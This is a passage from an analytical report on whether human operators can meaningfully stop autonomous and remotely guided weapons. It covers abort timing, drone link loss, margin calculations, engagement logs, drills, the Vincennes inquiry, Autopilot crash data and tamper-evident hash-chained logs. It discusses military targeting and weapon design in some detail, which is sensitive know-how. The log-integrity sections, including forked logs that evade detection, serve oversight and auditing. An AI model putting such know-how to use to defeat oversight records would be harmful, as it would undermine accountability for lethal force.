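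The last abort point depends on how sharply the munition can turn. Suppose a munition dives at 45 metres per second and needs 60 metres to pull up. Its last abort point is 1.3 seconds before impact. If the link takes 0.4 seconds in each direction, the operator has to send the command at least 1.7 seconds before impact. Because the video is also 0.4 seconds old, the operator has to send it while the munition on the screen still appears to be at least 2.1 seconds from impact.

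Diversion also requires somewhere harmless for the munition to land. Crews who guide bombs by laser can move the laser spot away from the target, and the bomb will follow it. They need to choose an empty place beforehand, because they will not have time to look for one while the bomb is falling.

### Stopping by default or continuing by default

All of these weapons continue their attacks unless a stop command reaches them. A designer could instead make the weapon stop unless someone keeps renewing consent. For instance, the console could send a fresh authorisation every half-second, and the munition would turn away if the messages stopped.

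Some missiles already work roughly like this. A semi-active radar missile homes in on the reflection of a radar beam that the launching ship or aircraft keeps pointed at the target. If the crew switch off the beam, the missile has nothing to follow and will probably miss. This works without a message having to reach the missile, but the crew do not control where it comes down.

If the link fails, a weapon that continues by default carries on with its attack, and the operator can no longer interrupt it. A weapon that stops by default ends the attack, even if the operator has fainted or the console has burned out. But an enemy can then protect a target by jamming the link, which makes this design unattractive to an army whose drones face jamming every day.

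Radio links also lose messages when nobody is jamming them. A console that renews consent every half-second sends 120 messages in a one-minute flight. If each message has a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. A munition that turned away after one missing message would almost never complete an attack. If it turned away only after three in a row, unwanted aborts would fall to about 1.4% of flights, but it would continue for about 1.5 seconds after the operator stopped renewing consent. A designer can reduce this delay by adding an ordinary abort command, which acts immediately whenever the link is working.

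The renewals also have to come from a person. If the console generates them automatically, they prove only that the link works, not that the operator consents. A pedal or handle that the operator must hold down is better evidence, though it can fail too. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a train driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the safety pedal in place, so the brakes did not engage. The derailment killed seven people, including the driver.

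The better default depends on the consequences of each mistake. For a drone searching a town for vehicles, a lost link is a good reason to abandon the attack, since doing so usually loses one drone and one opportunity. If a gun that protects a ship from missiles stops because of a broken cable, the crew could die. A mixed design could require renewed consent until the munition reaches a set distance from the target, then let it continue without consent. Setting that distance fixes the last abort point in advance, which makes it much easier to audit.

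US policy does not require either default. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or ask for operator input only when it cannot keep to its intended limits. The 2012 edition limited only time, while the 2023 edition added geographic area and left room for other constraints (Scharre, 2023). Neither edition names loss of the link as a limit, so a drone that loses its link while inside its area and permitted time could apparently continue, even though the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

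Under the 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost communications must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule allowed a weapon to finish an attack that a person had begun, without requiring that anyone still be able to call it off.

### Drones that finish an attack without their operators

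Ukraine now uses weapons of this kind in large numbers. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described "target lock" to Business Insider, and El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* repeats his account. The operator finds a target in the video and marks it, and the guidance software then keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link fails during the last seconds, the drone still completes the attack. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells this function as a module, the TFL-1, that fits various drones.

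The Hornet, an American-designed strike drone, has target lock and communicates through a Starlink terminal. A defence source told Janes that the drone can fly more than 200 km, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

The Hornet's link can fail because of jamming or the drone's own movements. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026) reported that Russia had deployed ten powerful systems to jam Starlink, which guides most Ukrainian strike drones, and that Ukraine had destroyed two of them. According to El HuffPost, a steep dive or a sharp manoeuvre can also break the connection, because the antenna loses its line of sight to the satellites. The dive is part of the attack, so on some flights the operator loses the ability to interrupt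 the Hornet without any action by the enemy.

A broken link moves the last abort point earlier. In a hypothetical case, a drone dives for 12 seconds and could physically turn away until two seconds before impact. If its antenna loses the satellites as the dive begins, the operator's last chance to stop it comes 12 seconds before impact instead of two. If a child runs into the street five seconds before impact, the child may be visible to the drone's camera, but the operator will not see the child or be able to stop the drone. A commander who knows that dives usually break the link should treat the start of the dive as the last abort point.

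Accounts differ on how the Hornet's targets are chosen. Zhluktenko said a person identifies and marks the target. According to a June article from Euromaidan Press (2026), the drone spots targets and its operator only approves them, so it does not need an unbroken connection. In both accounts, a person decides on each target before the link fails, so the Hornet used in this way is a remotely operated weapon. The state can truthfully say that a human chose the target, but not that a human could have stopped the attack after the link failed.

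Other drones respond differently to a lost signal. The maker of one Ukrainian-tested model says in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* that the drone can return home or fly on through the jamming until it regains satellite navigation. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says an operator can also guide a drone to an area where, if contact fails, it looks for a target by itself.

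A remotely operated drone that selects its own target after losing its link becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. The order of events then determines whether a person or the drone selected the target. If a truck was marked as the target at 10:31:04 and the link failed at 10:31:09, the operator selected it. If the link had already failed at 10:31:02, the drone did. An auditor needs both times and the drone's programmed response to link loss, because the airframe and the mission order would be the same in both cases.

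### Weapons without a link

Some weapons cannot be interrupted after launch. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives on them without an operator's command. The earliest Shahed drones also flew without operator input, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia’s drones deadlier—and harder to jam*, but they followed programmed routes to fixed coordinates and did not choose targets.

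On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They flew in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. Ukrainian investigators believe an operator programmed each drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where software on a small Nvidia computer picked the final target, for example propane tanks.

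If this is correct, the last abort point was the launch. A supervisor who learned a minute later that there were people at the pumps could not have stopped the attack. Humans could control it only by choosing its place and time and what the software was trained to attack.

The investigators reached this conclusion without an engagement log. Some drones failed to explode, and the one that killed the three people reportedly carried an unencrypted computer, so experts could examine its code and stored terrain images. But the findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage shown to reporters came from other drones in the attacks. The missing antenna is still unusually simple evidence. Once investigators establish that a drone had no receiver, they can reject the claim of a live interrupt without checking whether the drone was in contact at the critical moment, as they would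 have to if they found a working receiver.

The lack of a link to an operator is more serious on longer flights. The expert interviewed for UNN warned that during a 200 km flight without an operator, an error could make a drone dangerous to friendly forces or civilians. At 150 km an hour, such a flight takes 80 minutes, during which nobody could correct the error.

### Calculating the time margin

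For a weapon that does have an interrupt, the time margin *M* is

*M* = (*A* − *W*) − *E* − *H*

where *A* is the last abort point, *W* is the time of the first adequate warning, *E* is the sum of the machine and link delays, and *H* is the time the operator needs to notice, understand, decide and act.

In an invented example, a system defends a ship against an object approaching at 300 metres per second. It declares the object a threat at 6 km and fires at 3 km, and nobody can recall the shot. The object takes 10 seconds to cover the 3 km between those points, so *A* − *W* is 10 seconds. Delays of 0.5 seconds each in the display, the link and the weapon make *E* 1.5 seconds, which leaves 8.5 seconds for the operator. If the operator needs 4 seconds, the margin is 4.5 seconds.

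Six such objects arriving together leave about 1.4 seconds for each, provided the operator handles them in turn and the equipment delays overlap. The table uses the same four seconds per decision and gives the margin for the last decision:

| Situation | Time for the operator | Time per decision | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, declared at 6 km | 8.5 s | 8.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Six threats, declared at 6 km | 8.5 s | 1.4 s | −15.5 s |
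| Six threats, declared at 9 km | 18.5 s | 3.1 s | −5.5 s |
| Six threats at 6 km, one command to hold all fire | 8.5 s | 8.5 s | 4.5 s |

With six threats declared at 6 km, the operator could judge two before the system fired. Declaring them at 9 km adds 10 seconds, enough to judge four in total. The system would have to declare all six at nearly 11 km to give the operator just enough time to judge them, a margin of zero. The horizon also limits how early the system can give warning, because a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 km away. Against a single missile flying at 900 metres per second, the 10 seconds in the example fall to 3.3, and the operator has 1.8.

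A single command to hold all fire makes the margin positive again, because the operator makes one decision instead of six. It also leaves the ship undefended against any real missiles. If the gun could still stop a missile at 1.5 km, the operator would gain five seconds after the hold, enough to examine one more track and release the gun against it. The command is useful when one doubtful track is a reason to doubt them all, as it was with the identical false tracks on the Patriot screens, but much less useful when five real missiles and one friendly helicopter are approaching.

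The result is sensitive to small design choices. If the console accepts no new command until the weapon has carried out the previous one, the link and weapon delays recur for each of the six threats and total six seconds. The display takes another half-second, which leaves the operator 3.5 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds per threat.

Average delays can mislead in the same way. If jamming stretches the link delay from 0.5 to 3 seconds in one engagement out of 20, the operator has only 6 seconds in that one. An average margin from an armed force's trials doesn't establish the margin in an engagement where someone died, so an auditor should use the delays measured in that engagement.

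The choice of *W* is the part of the calculation that is easiest to dispute. The example measures *W* from the moment the system declares a threat, but the declaration doesn't give the operator any reason to think the system is wrong. If the first sign of a mistake is a transponder reply six seconds later, only four seconds remain before the last abort point. Subtracting 1.5 seconds for the equipment leaves 2.5 seconds, so an operator who needs four seconds has a margin of −1.5 seconds. Because an earlier starting time makes the operator look more at fault, a state that wanted to blame its operator would disagree with the operator's lawyer about which starting time to use.

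### Data needed to reconstruct the margin

A log can support this calculation only if every part of the chain contributes its own entries:

| Part of the chain | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| Display | When the sensor data arrived, when the screen changed, and which warnings and status markers were visible |
| Input | Which console had authority to stop the weapon, whether its control was enabled, and the time and track for each use of it |
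| Authentication | Which key each end was using, and every command the weapon rejected, with the reason |
| Link | Numbered test messages, with the times of sending and receipt at both ends, and any signs of jamming |
| Fire-control computer | The mode, the programmed response to link loss, the arrival and effect of each command, and the current estimate of the last abort point |
| Firing circuit, fuze or fins | Sensor readings of their actual position, and the latest self-test |

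Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but it does not list entries like these.

Assessing link health requires records from both ends because each end has only part of the evidence. If the console sends a test message and gets no reply, either the message or the reply may have been lost. If only the reply was lost, an abort command would still have worked. Only the weapon's record can show which was lost, and a munition that explodes on its target destroys that record unless it has already transmitted a copy.

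An auditor can time the loss of the link only to within the interval between test messages. With a message every half-second, the uncertainty is about half a second, but with one every five seconds it is longer than the 4.5-second margin in the example. The clocks that record the times must also agree closely, since a half-second clock error distorts the result as much as a half-second delay.

The status of the control is easy to overlook. A hold-fire switch may be in working order but have no effect because the system is taking commands from a different console or the current mode disables the switch. The log should therefore record continuously whether pressing the switch at that console would have had an effect, not only what happened when someone pressed it.

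The log has to record the last abort point as a series of estimates, because it can change. If the ship's system fires at 4 km because a second threat has appeared, the last abort point comes 3.3 seconds earlier than planned. The fire-control computer already calculates the firing time, so storing each new estimate should take little extra work. The display could also count down to the last abort point. An auditor could then compare the time the operator actually had with the time he had reason to think he had.

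### When the operator had time but no control

A working interrupt cannot make up for a negative margin, so time cannot be just one item in a general score for human control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) rates software weapons from 0 to 1 on how well a state can understand, predict, override and audit them, and on how much time it has to intervene. It then averages the ratings, with illustrative weights of 30% for override and 10% for time.

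A weapon with instantaneous effects would score 0 for time. With full marks for everything else, its average would still be 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.875 in one of Nayak and colleagues' examples. Because an average can hide a low score, they require a separate check of each score. The same precaution makes sense for physical weapons.

An operator can have a positive margin and still have no control over the outcome. About seven minutes passed between the take-off of Iran Air Flight 655 and the launch from USS Vincennes. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, one of the errors behind the attack was the accidental misuse of an indicator on the identification supervisor's console. The supervisor had apparently left the transponder query aimed near the airport after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up a military aircraft's reply. More time would have helped only if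 someone had used it to repeat the query with the indicator on the airliner.

Control also requires that the operator be allowed to interrupt. A junior sailor may have eight seconds, a clear picture and a working switch, but be under standing orders not to hold fire without the captain's permission. If reaching the captain takes ten seconds, the real margin is negative, even though every machine in the chain worked as designed. To detect this, an auditor would need the orders in force that day and the recordings of the ship's internal communications.

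## What a log can show when nobody intervened

In most engagements by a supervised weapon, nobody uses the interrupt. Suppose an automatic gun protects an airbase against small drones. At 02:14:18 it marks an approaching object as hostile, and at 02:14:30 it fires. The supervising operator does nothing in between, so the log contains no command from her console.

Three explanations fit this log. The operator may have examined the track, agreed that it should be engaged and let the gun fire. She may have been able to stop the gun but was reading a message on another screen. Or she may have been unable to stop it, because her hold-fire switch didn't work, the warning came too late or the display gave her no way to recognise a mistake.

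A log records only what happened, so if nobody tried to stop an attack, it doesn't directly show whether the operator could have stopped it. Similarly, a smoke alarm may have been silent for a year because there was no fire or because its battery is flat. The owner can check the battery, press the test button or, less reliably, consider how much smoke there has been. An auditor can check a weapon in similar ways.

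### Evidence about the operator and her equipment

A record helps an auditor only if it is more likely under one explanation of what happened than under another. Suppose attentive operators press "acknowledge" for 98% of tracks, and inattentive ones press it for 90% out of habit. A logged acknowledgement then multiplies the odds that the operator was paying attention by only 98/90, or about 1.09. If attentive operators open the details of 40% of tracks and inattentive ones open 2%, a logged opening multiplies the odds by 20. These percentages are invented, but an armed force could measure real ones by filming crews in a simulator.

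| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the display | Whether the operator had a visible reason to object | Whether she looked at it |
| Gaze tracking | Whether her eyes rested on the track, and for how long | Whether she understood what she saw |
| Inputs, such as opening the track's details | That she was working on this track | Whether she could have stopped the gun |
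| Link tests and readings from the firing circuit | Whether a hold command would have worked | Whether she could have sent it in time |
| Earlier interrupts on the same equipment | That an operator could stop the gun on those occasions | Whether the same was true this time |

People can look straight at something without taking it in, so gaze data can't prove that an operator was paying attention. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists several ways a weapon's controller can lack awareness, including poor knowledge of the system, too much trust in it and too little knowledge of the surroundings. An operator with any of these problems may still look at the right symbol.

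Failed attempts to intervene are especially useful evidence. If the log contains a hold command that reached the gun 0.3 seconds after it fired, the operator was paying attention and tried to stop the shot, but was too late. The log therefore has to keep commands that had no effect as well as those that worked.

Some evidence that an armed force might offer does little to show whether the operator was attentive, distracted or powerless. A login record shows only that she was on duty. Proof that the object was a hostile drone does not help, because the gun would have hit it in all three cases. Her own statement that she agreed is weak evidence, since a distracted operator would have a strong reason to say the same.

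Agreement is the hardest of the three explanations to establish, because the operator must have been able to intervene, paid attention and judged that the engagement should go ahead. The strongest evidence would be a log showing that she looked at the track for three seconds, opened its details, and had a live switch and a working link until the gun fired. Even then, she may have been undecided when time ran out.

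### Long runs without an interrupt

An auditor with the logs of many engagements can ask how surprising it is that nobody ever intervened. In an invented example, able operators would interrupt 1% of engagements and unable ones would interrupt none. The auditor begins by considering the two possibilities equally likely. If the operators are able, the probability of *n* engagements without an interrupt is 0.99ⁿ. If they are unable, it is 1. Bayes' rule then gives

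*P*(able, given no interrupts) = 0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 1)

For 100 engagements, 0.99ⁿ is 0.366, and the probability that the operators are able to interrupt falls from 50% to about 27%. For 500 engagements it falls to 0.7%. On these assumptions, 500 engagements without an interrupt are strong evidence that the operators were unable to interrupt, though an armed force might present them as a sign that its operators were satisfied with the weapon.

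"Unable" here includes any supervisor who would never interrupt in practice. A supervisor who sleeps through every shift produces the same record of uninterrupted engagements as one whose switch is disconnected, so the calculation cannot distinguish inattention from inability.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1%:

| Share of engagements an able operator would interrupt | Probability of "able" after 100 without an interrupt | After 500 |
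|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 49% |

The share of engagements that an able operator would interrupt is roughly the weapon's error rate multiplied by the proportion of errors the operator would catch, plus any interrupts made when the operator wrongly doubts the weapon. Auditors rarely know these figures. In the log, an error that nobody noticed looks like a correct engagement. Trials measure the error rate under trial conditions, and the rate in combat may be very different. In Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

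If the weapon is extremely accurate, its operators have almost no reason to intervene, so the auditor can learn very little from even 500 engagements without an intervention about whether they could have stopped it. Mistaken interrupts are useful evidence because an operator who needlessly stops a good shot still shows that her control worked.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. An auditor who had inspected the equipment and was 90% sure that the operators were able to intervene would still be 77% sure after 100 engagements without an intervention, but only about 6% sure after 500.

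The formula also treats each engagement as a separate opportunity to object. If a system fires a hundred shots at drones during one night's raid, with no friendly aircraft in the sky, a sensible operator might not have stopped any of them. It would be better to count only engagements in which the display showed a reason for doubt.

Another assumption is that operators are either always able to interrupt an engagement or never able to. If the link works in half of all engagements, and operators interrupt 2% of the engagements in which it works, they interrupt 1% overall. The rate would be the same if the link always worked and they objected half as often, so counting interrupts cannot separate the two cases. The method can therefore test a supervisory arrangement over months, but it is of little use for deciding whether someone could have stopped one particular shot.

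### Unannounced drills

A drill gives the auditor an engagement in which the right response is known. In one possible design, software adds a simulated aircraft to the operator's display and marks it as a missile, while a block on the firing circuit prevents a launch. Nobody warns the crew. The log shows whether someone held fire before the last abort point. Airport X-ray machines already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage.

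If crews succeed in 59 out of 59 independent drills, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that their success rate is at least 95%. A crew with a true rate of exactly 95% would get through 59 drills without a failure only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), and a worse crew would do so less often. With one failure, the auditor needs 93 drills to support the same claim. To claim a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the auditor needs 299 drills without a failure.

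These figures hold only for conditions like those in the drills. Fifty-nine successes against a single intruder on quiet nights are little evidence of how crews would perform against six intruders with a jammed radar. The auditor would need eight sets of 59 drills, or 472 in total, to cover every combination of day or night, clear or jammed links, and light or heavy attacks. The drills also have to be independent, which they are not if one crew tells the next what to expect or if the same excellent crew does all of them.

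Frequent drills can also change the performance they measure. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A crew that gets a false track every week will probably be better at spotting errors than a crew that gets one a year. Regular drills may improve supervision, but their results apply only while the drills continue.

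False tracks can also be dangerous, because a crew could mistake a real missile for a drill or miss it while dealing with a simulated one. Armed forces might reasonably restrict false tracks to quiet periods and training ranges, although this makes the conditions less like combat. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) proposed a version for training ranges, in which some of the target drones in live missile exercises would fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets.

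An auditor can use drill results and logs with no interventions to check conclusions drawn from either one. If crews pass all 59 drills but have not interrupted any of 500 real engagements, inability to interrupt is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the weapon's behavior gave them fewer reasons to interrupt than the auditor assumed, or they are more alert in drills than on ordinary duty.

### The recordings from USS Vincennes

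The Vincennes inquiry is an unusually well-documented attempt to judge what people did from what a weapon system recorded. The Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for the ship's magnetic tapes three days after the attack. Analysts extracted the airliner's position, height and transponder signals second by second, and reconstructed which buttons many of the console operators had pressed. The investigators compared the tape data with testimony and written logs, and combined them all into one timeline.

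The comparison exposed large errors of memory. One crew member recalled the aircraft at 7,700 feet when it was 15 nautical miles away, but the system recorded it at 11,000 feet. Others remembered about 7,800 feet at the time of the launch, when it was at 12,950 feet and still climbing. The investigators could partly explain the figure of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The air control supervisor had apparently remembered a real reading but placed it too early. Without time stamps, the investigators could not have discovered this.

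The recorded button presses also helped explain the misdirected transponder query that probably led the crew to mistake the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They showed that the identification supervisor had kept the airliner's track selected for almost 90 seconds after take-off while the query stayed aimed near the airport.

Recordings can also correct official statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reports that, while the first tapes were arriving at Dahlgren, the Pentagon's spokesman was backing away from earlier claims that the airliner had been as much as five miles outside its commercial corridor. The inquiry established that it had been inside the corridor throughout.

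Analysts learned least from the tapes about the three people who mattered most: the captain, the tactical action officer and the captain's chief adviser on air defence. They could not extract data from the display system these three used, so they could not determine what the three had done at their consoles. The captain testified that he relied on his officers' reports and did not normally use the readout that would have given him the aircraft's height. The large screens in front of him could not show height in real time.

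The tapes also did not capture an objection. At about 06:51, three minutes before the launch, an officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft was possibly commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this. Investigators learned of the exchange only because people described it afterwards. An engagement log of every button press, without sound or video, would have contained no sign that anyone in the room had expressed doubt.

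Senior officers agreed about the aircraft's altitude but disagreed about whether the air defence adviser should be censured. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, observed that the adviser could have seen at a glance on his console that the aircraft was climbing, and gave him a letter of censure for passing on false reports without checking them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that nobody could double-check every report in combat, and the secretary of defense withdrew the letter on his advice. Only 20 to 30 seconds had passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The tapes could show that the correct altitude was available during that time, but not whether a competent officer under such pressure would have checked it.

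### Replaying an engagement to a fresh crew

An auditor can investigate such a question by replaying the engagement to other crews. The auditor would load the logged displays into a simulator, add the recorded voices, and give each crew the same controls as the original operators. The crews must not know how the engagement ended. The auditor should also mix the engagement with many ordinary ones, because a crew that sees only one will guess that something is wrong with it.

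Suppose 20 crews take part and 14 hold fire before the last abort point. The display evidently showed a reason to intervene and left time to do it, which points towards inattention or poor judgement by the original operator. With so few crews, the share of all crews who would have held fire could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If none of the 20 hold fire, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such crews would have done so. In that case, the interrupt offered very little protection in that engagement, even if it worked perfectly.

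Replay also reduces the hindsight bias that Hawley accused the Army board of in the F/A-18 case, because a fresh crew does not know what the target turned out to be.

The main weakness of a replay is that a recording cannot respond. If a new crew queries the transponder again or asks another ship for its opinion, the simulator has to supply an invented answer. The new crew also knows that nobody will die. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats with a jammed gun at the time, and one sharp turn threw books and equipment to the floor. A replay in a quiet building would make the captain's task look easier than it was.

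No fresh crews seem to have replayed that engagement for the inquiry, but Admiral Crowe and the secretary of defense watched a partial reconstruction at a mock-up of the Aegis combat system in Virginia. Crowe concluded that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest of the display, and recommended changes to the screens. Replay can therefore reveal faults in the equipment as well as in the crew.

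The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the aircraft on its own radar. Two of its crew thought it was an Iranian airliner, and its captain decided that it was no threat. This is evidence that the available data supported a better judgement. But the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not in a gunfight, so its captain's decision does not prove that the captain of the Vincennes could have reached the same conclusion in time.

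### Crashes of cars that drivers were supervising

Car crash investigators have applied similar reasoning to many more logs. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary, much like the operator supervising a weapon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use and described the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

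In 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to measure how long the hazard was visible, counting from the moment it would have come into the view of an attentive driver:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

NHTSA also used the cars' logs to establish how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Together, the two measurements suggest that many drivers had time to act but were not watching the road.

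The inference is easier for cars than for weapons. No driver wants to hit a parked fire engine, so one who didn't intervene was either inattentive or unable to act. A weapon's operator often agrees with the engagement, so a long interval without a command is not suspicious by itself. NHTSA's method would work best for engagements that no informed operator would have allowed, such as an attack on a friendly aircraft.

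The 42 crashes in the range from two to five seconds are harder to classify, because the result depends on how fast the investigator thinks an attentive driver would have responded. Even five seconds is not much longer than the median of 4.6 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took to resume control while watching the road. A weapon's auditor would also have to decide when the "hazard" became visible. A lorry across the road is obvious on video, but the sign that a track is a friendly aircraft may be one number among dozens on a screen.

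Tesla's own monitoring was weak evidence that drivers were paying attention. The drivers in these crashes had met the cars' criteria for engagement. Earlier in the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's finding that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action to avoid the crash. Logs from a weapon that requires its supervisor to press a button every minute would probably also make inattentive supervisors look attentive.

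According to Fortune, NHTSA found that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A log that recorded control only at the moment of impact would have shown the driver in control. For the same reason, an auditor who finds that a gun was in manual mode when it fired should check how long it had been in that mode.

NHTSA saw a pattern across more than a hundred crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and attributed it partly to the design, which did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In a single crash, a distracted driver can seem to be the whole explanation. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot. An auditor with many weapon logs might similarly find that supervisors at several bases had failed in the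 same way, and look for the cause in the console or the training.

Like the Patriot inquiries, NHTSA's figures leave out cases where people caught the problem in time. Weapon auditors could avoid this omission by collecting logs of all engagements, including those a supervisor cancelled.

### The event recorder in UN Regulation 157

Cars with more advanced automation already carry a recorder designed to show whether a person or the machine was driving. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on suitable roads and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). According to the copy of its text on MarkLines, a car industry information service, the driver can override the system at any time, and the car must be able to stop if the driver does not respond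 properly to a request to take over.

The regulation calls the recorder a "data storage system for automated driving". It stores short, dated entries for particular events, and most of them have a plausible equivalent in a supervised weapon:

| Entry in the car's recorder | Equivalent for a weapon |
|---|---|
| Activation of the system | Activation in automatic mode |
| Deactivation, and whether by a switch, steering, braking or accelerating | Interrupt, and which control the operator used |
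| Request to take over, and the reason | Warning to the supervisor, and the reason |
| Driver input that the system reduced or suppressed | Operator command that the weapon ignored or limited |
| Automatic manoeuvre to minimise risk | Automatic hold or diversion |
| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | Failure of the switch, link or firing circuit |

The entries for requests and suppressed inputs are the most useful for judging an operator who did not intervene. A request entry would show that the weapon alerted her and when. A suppressed input entry would show that she tried to interrupt the weapon but it did not carry out the command, which a record of successful interrupts would omit.

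The recorder also captures some evidence of attention. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of readiness in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control. Otherwise, it asks the driver to take over, and the recorder stores "driver unavailability" as the reason. This is better than checking for hands on the wheel, though a driver who is blinking and moving may still be thinking about something else.

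The recorder's time stamps are too coarse for many weapons. The regulation accepts an error of one second, which is adequate for a driver who has at least ten seconds to respond to a request before the car begins to stop by itself. An operator with a margin of half a second would need much finer timing. But the recorder preserves the order of events that share a time stamp, which would help an auditor tell whether a hold command came before or after a shot.

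Regulators have since decided that recorders must store more than event entries. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. A summary on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs describes a recorder for such vehicles that also stores continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an April correction to the draft rules made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. Investigators can use the images to check whether the car correctly classified what was on the road.

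In a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers and their suppliers suggest that ordinary crash recorders cover a longer period, storing drowsiness warnings from the ten minutes before a collision and distraction warnings from the last four minutes. A comparable weapon log could show that a supervisor who missed a warning at 02:14:18 had been getting drowsy since 02:06.

Silence would be harder to interpret in a weapon's log than in a car's because the two machines respond to it differently. Under Regulation 157, a car stops if its driver ignores a request to take over, so nobody needs to know whether the driver agreed with what the car was doing. Most supervised weapons fire unless the supervisor intervenes. To make her silence less ambiguous, the console could occasionally prompt her to identify an object before it displays the weapon's classification. Her answers would give an auditor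 regular evidence of independent judgement, but the prompts would add to her workload, and the fastest engagements would leave no time for them.

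## Whether the records are complete and true

Replays and drills help an auditor only if the log they start from is sound. In the airbase log, the gun marks an object as hostile at 02:14:18 and fires at 02:14:30, which gives the operator 12 seconds. If the warning really appeared at 02:14:27, she had three. A trustworthy record needs four separate properties, and the lack of any one of them could hide an error like this or something worse:

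| Property | How the airbase log could lack it | Would a hash reveal this? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered since sealing | A week later, someone changes the warning time from 02:14:27 to 02:14:18 | Yes, if an outsider holds the original hash |
| Accurate when sealed | The software logged the warning nine seconds before the screen showed it | No |
| Part of a complete set | The gun also fired at 01:50, and no record of that shot exists | No |
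| Reliable times | The console's clock was nine seconds slow | No |

A hash secures only the first property because it is computed only from the bits in the file. If the log records a light aircraft as a "hostile drone", the hash function converts that entry into a code as it would a true one. Altmann wrote that hashing could ensure that a state hands over "correct and complete" information. It can do so for a single sealed file, but it can't ensure that the file describes events correctly or that the equipment made every file it should have.

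### Linking the entries of a log

A hash chain protects a whole log by making each entry's code depend on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record and ‖ joins two strings. If someone deletes the entry showing that the hold-fire switch was disabled, the codes after it no longer match the records. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) points out that altering, reordering or omitting any item changes the last code. Two auditors can therefore check that they hold the same log by comparing only that short code.

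In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain in a recorder for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long series of actions on computers. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It did not detect changes to the final entry, which may well be the shot in an engagement log, because no later entry depended on it. The recorder detected these changes too once it sealed the entries in batches of 100, each with its own overall code.

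Someone can still rewrite part of a chained log and recompute every later code, which produces a second log as consistent as the first. Bindschaedler and colleagues produced ten such forked logs. Their recorder detected none of them by itself, but it detected all ten once it could compare them with codes stored elsewhere.

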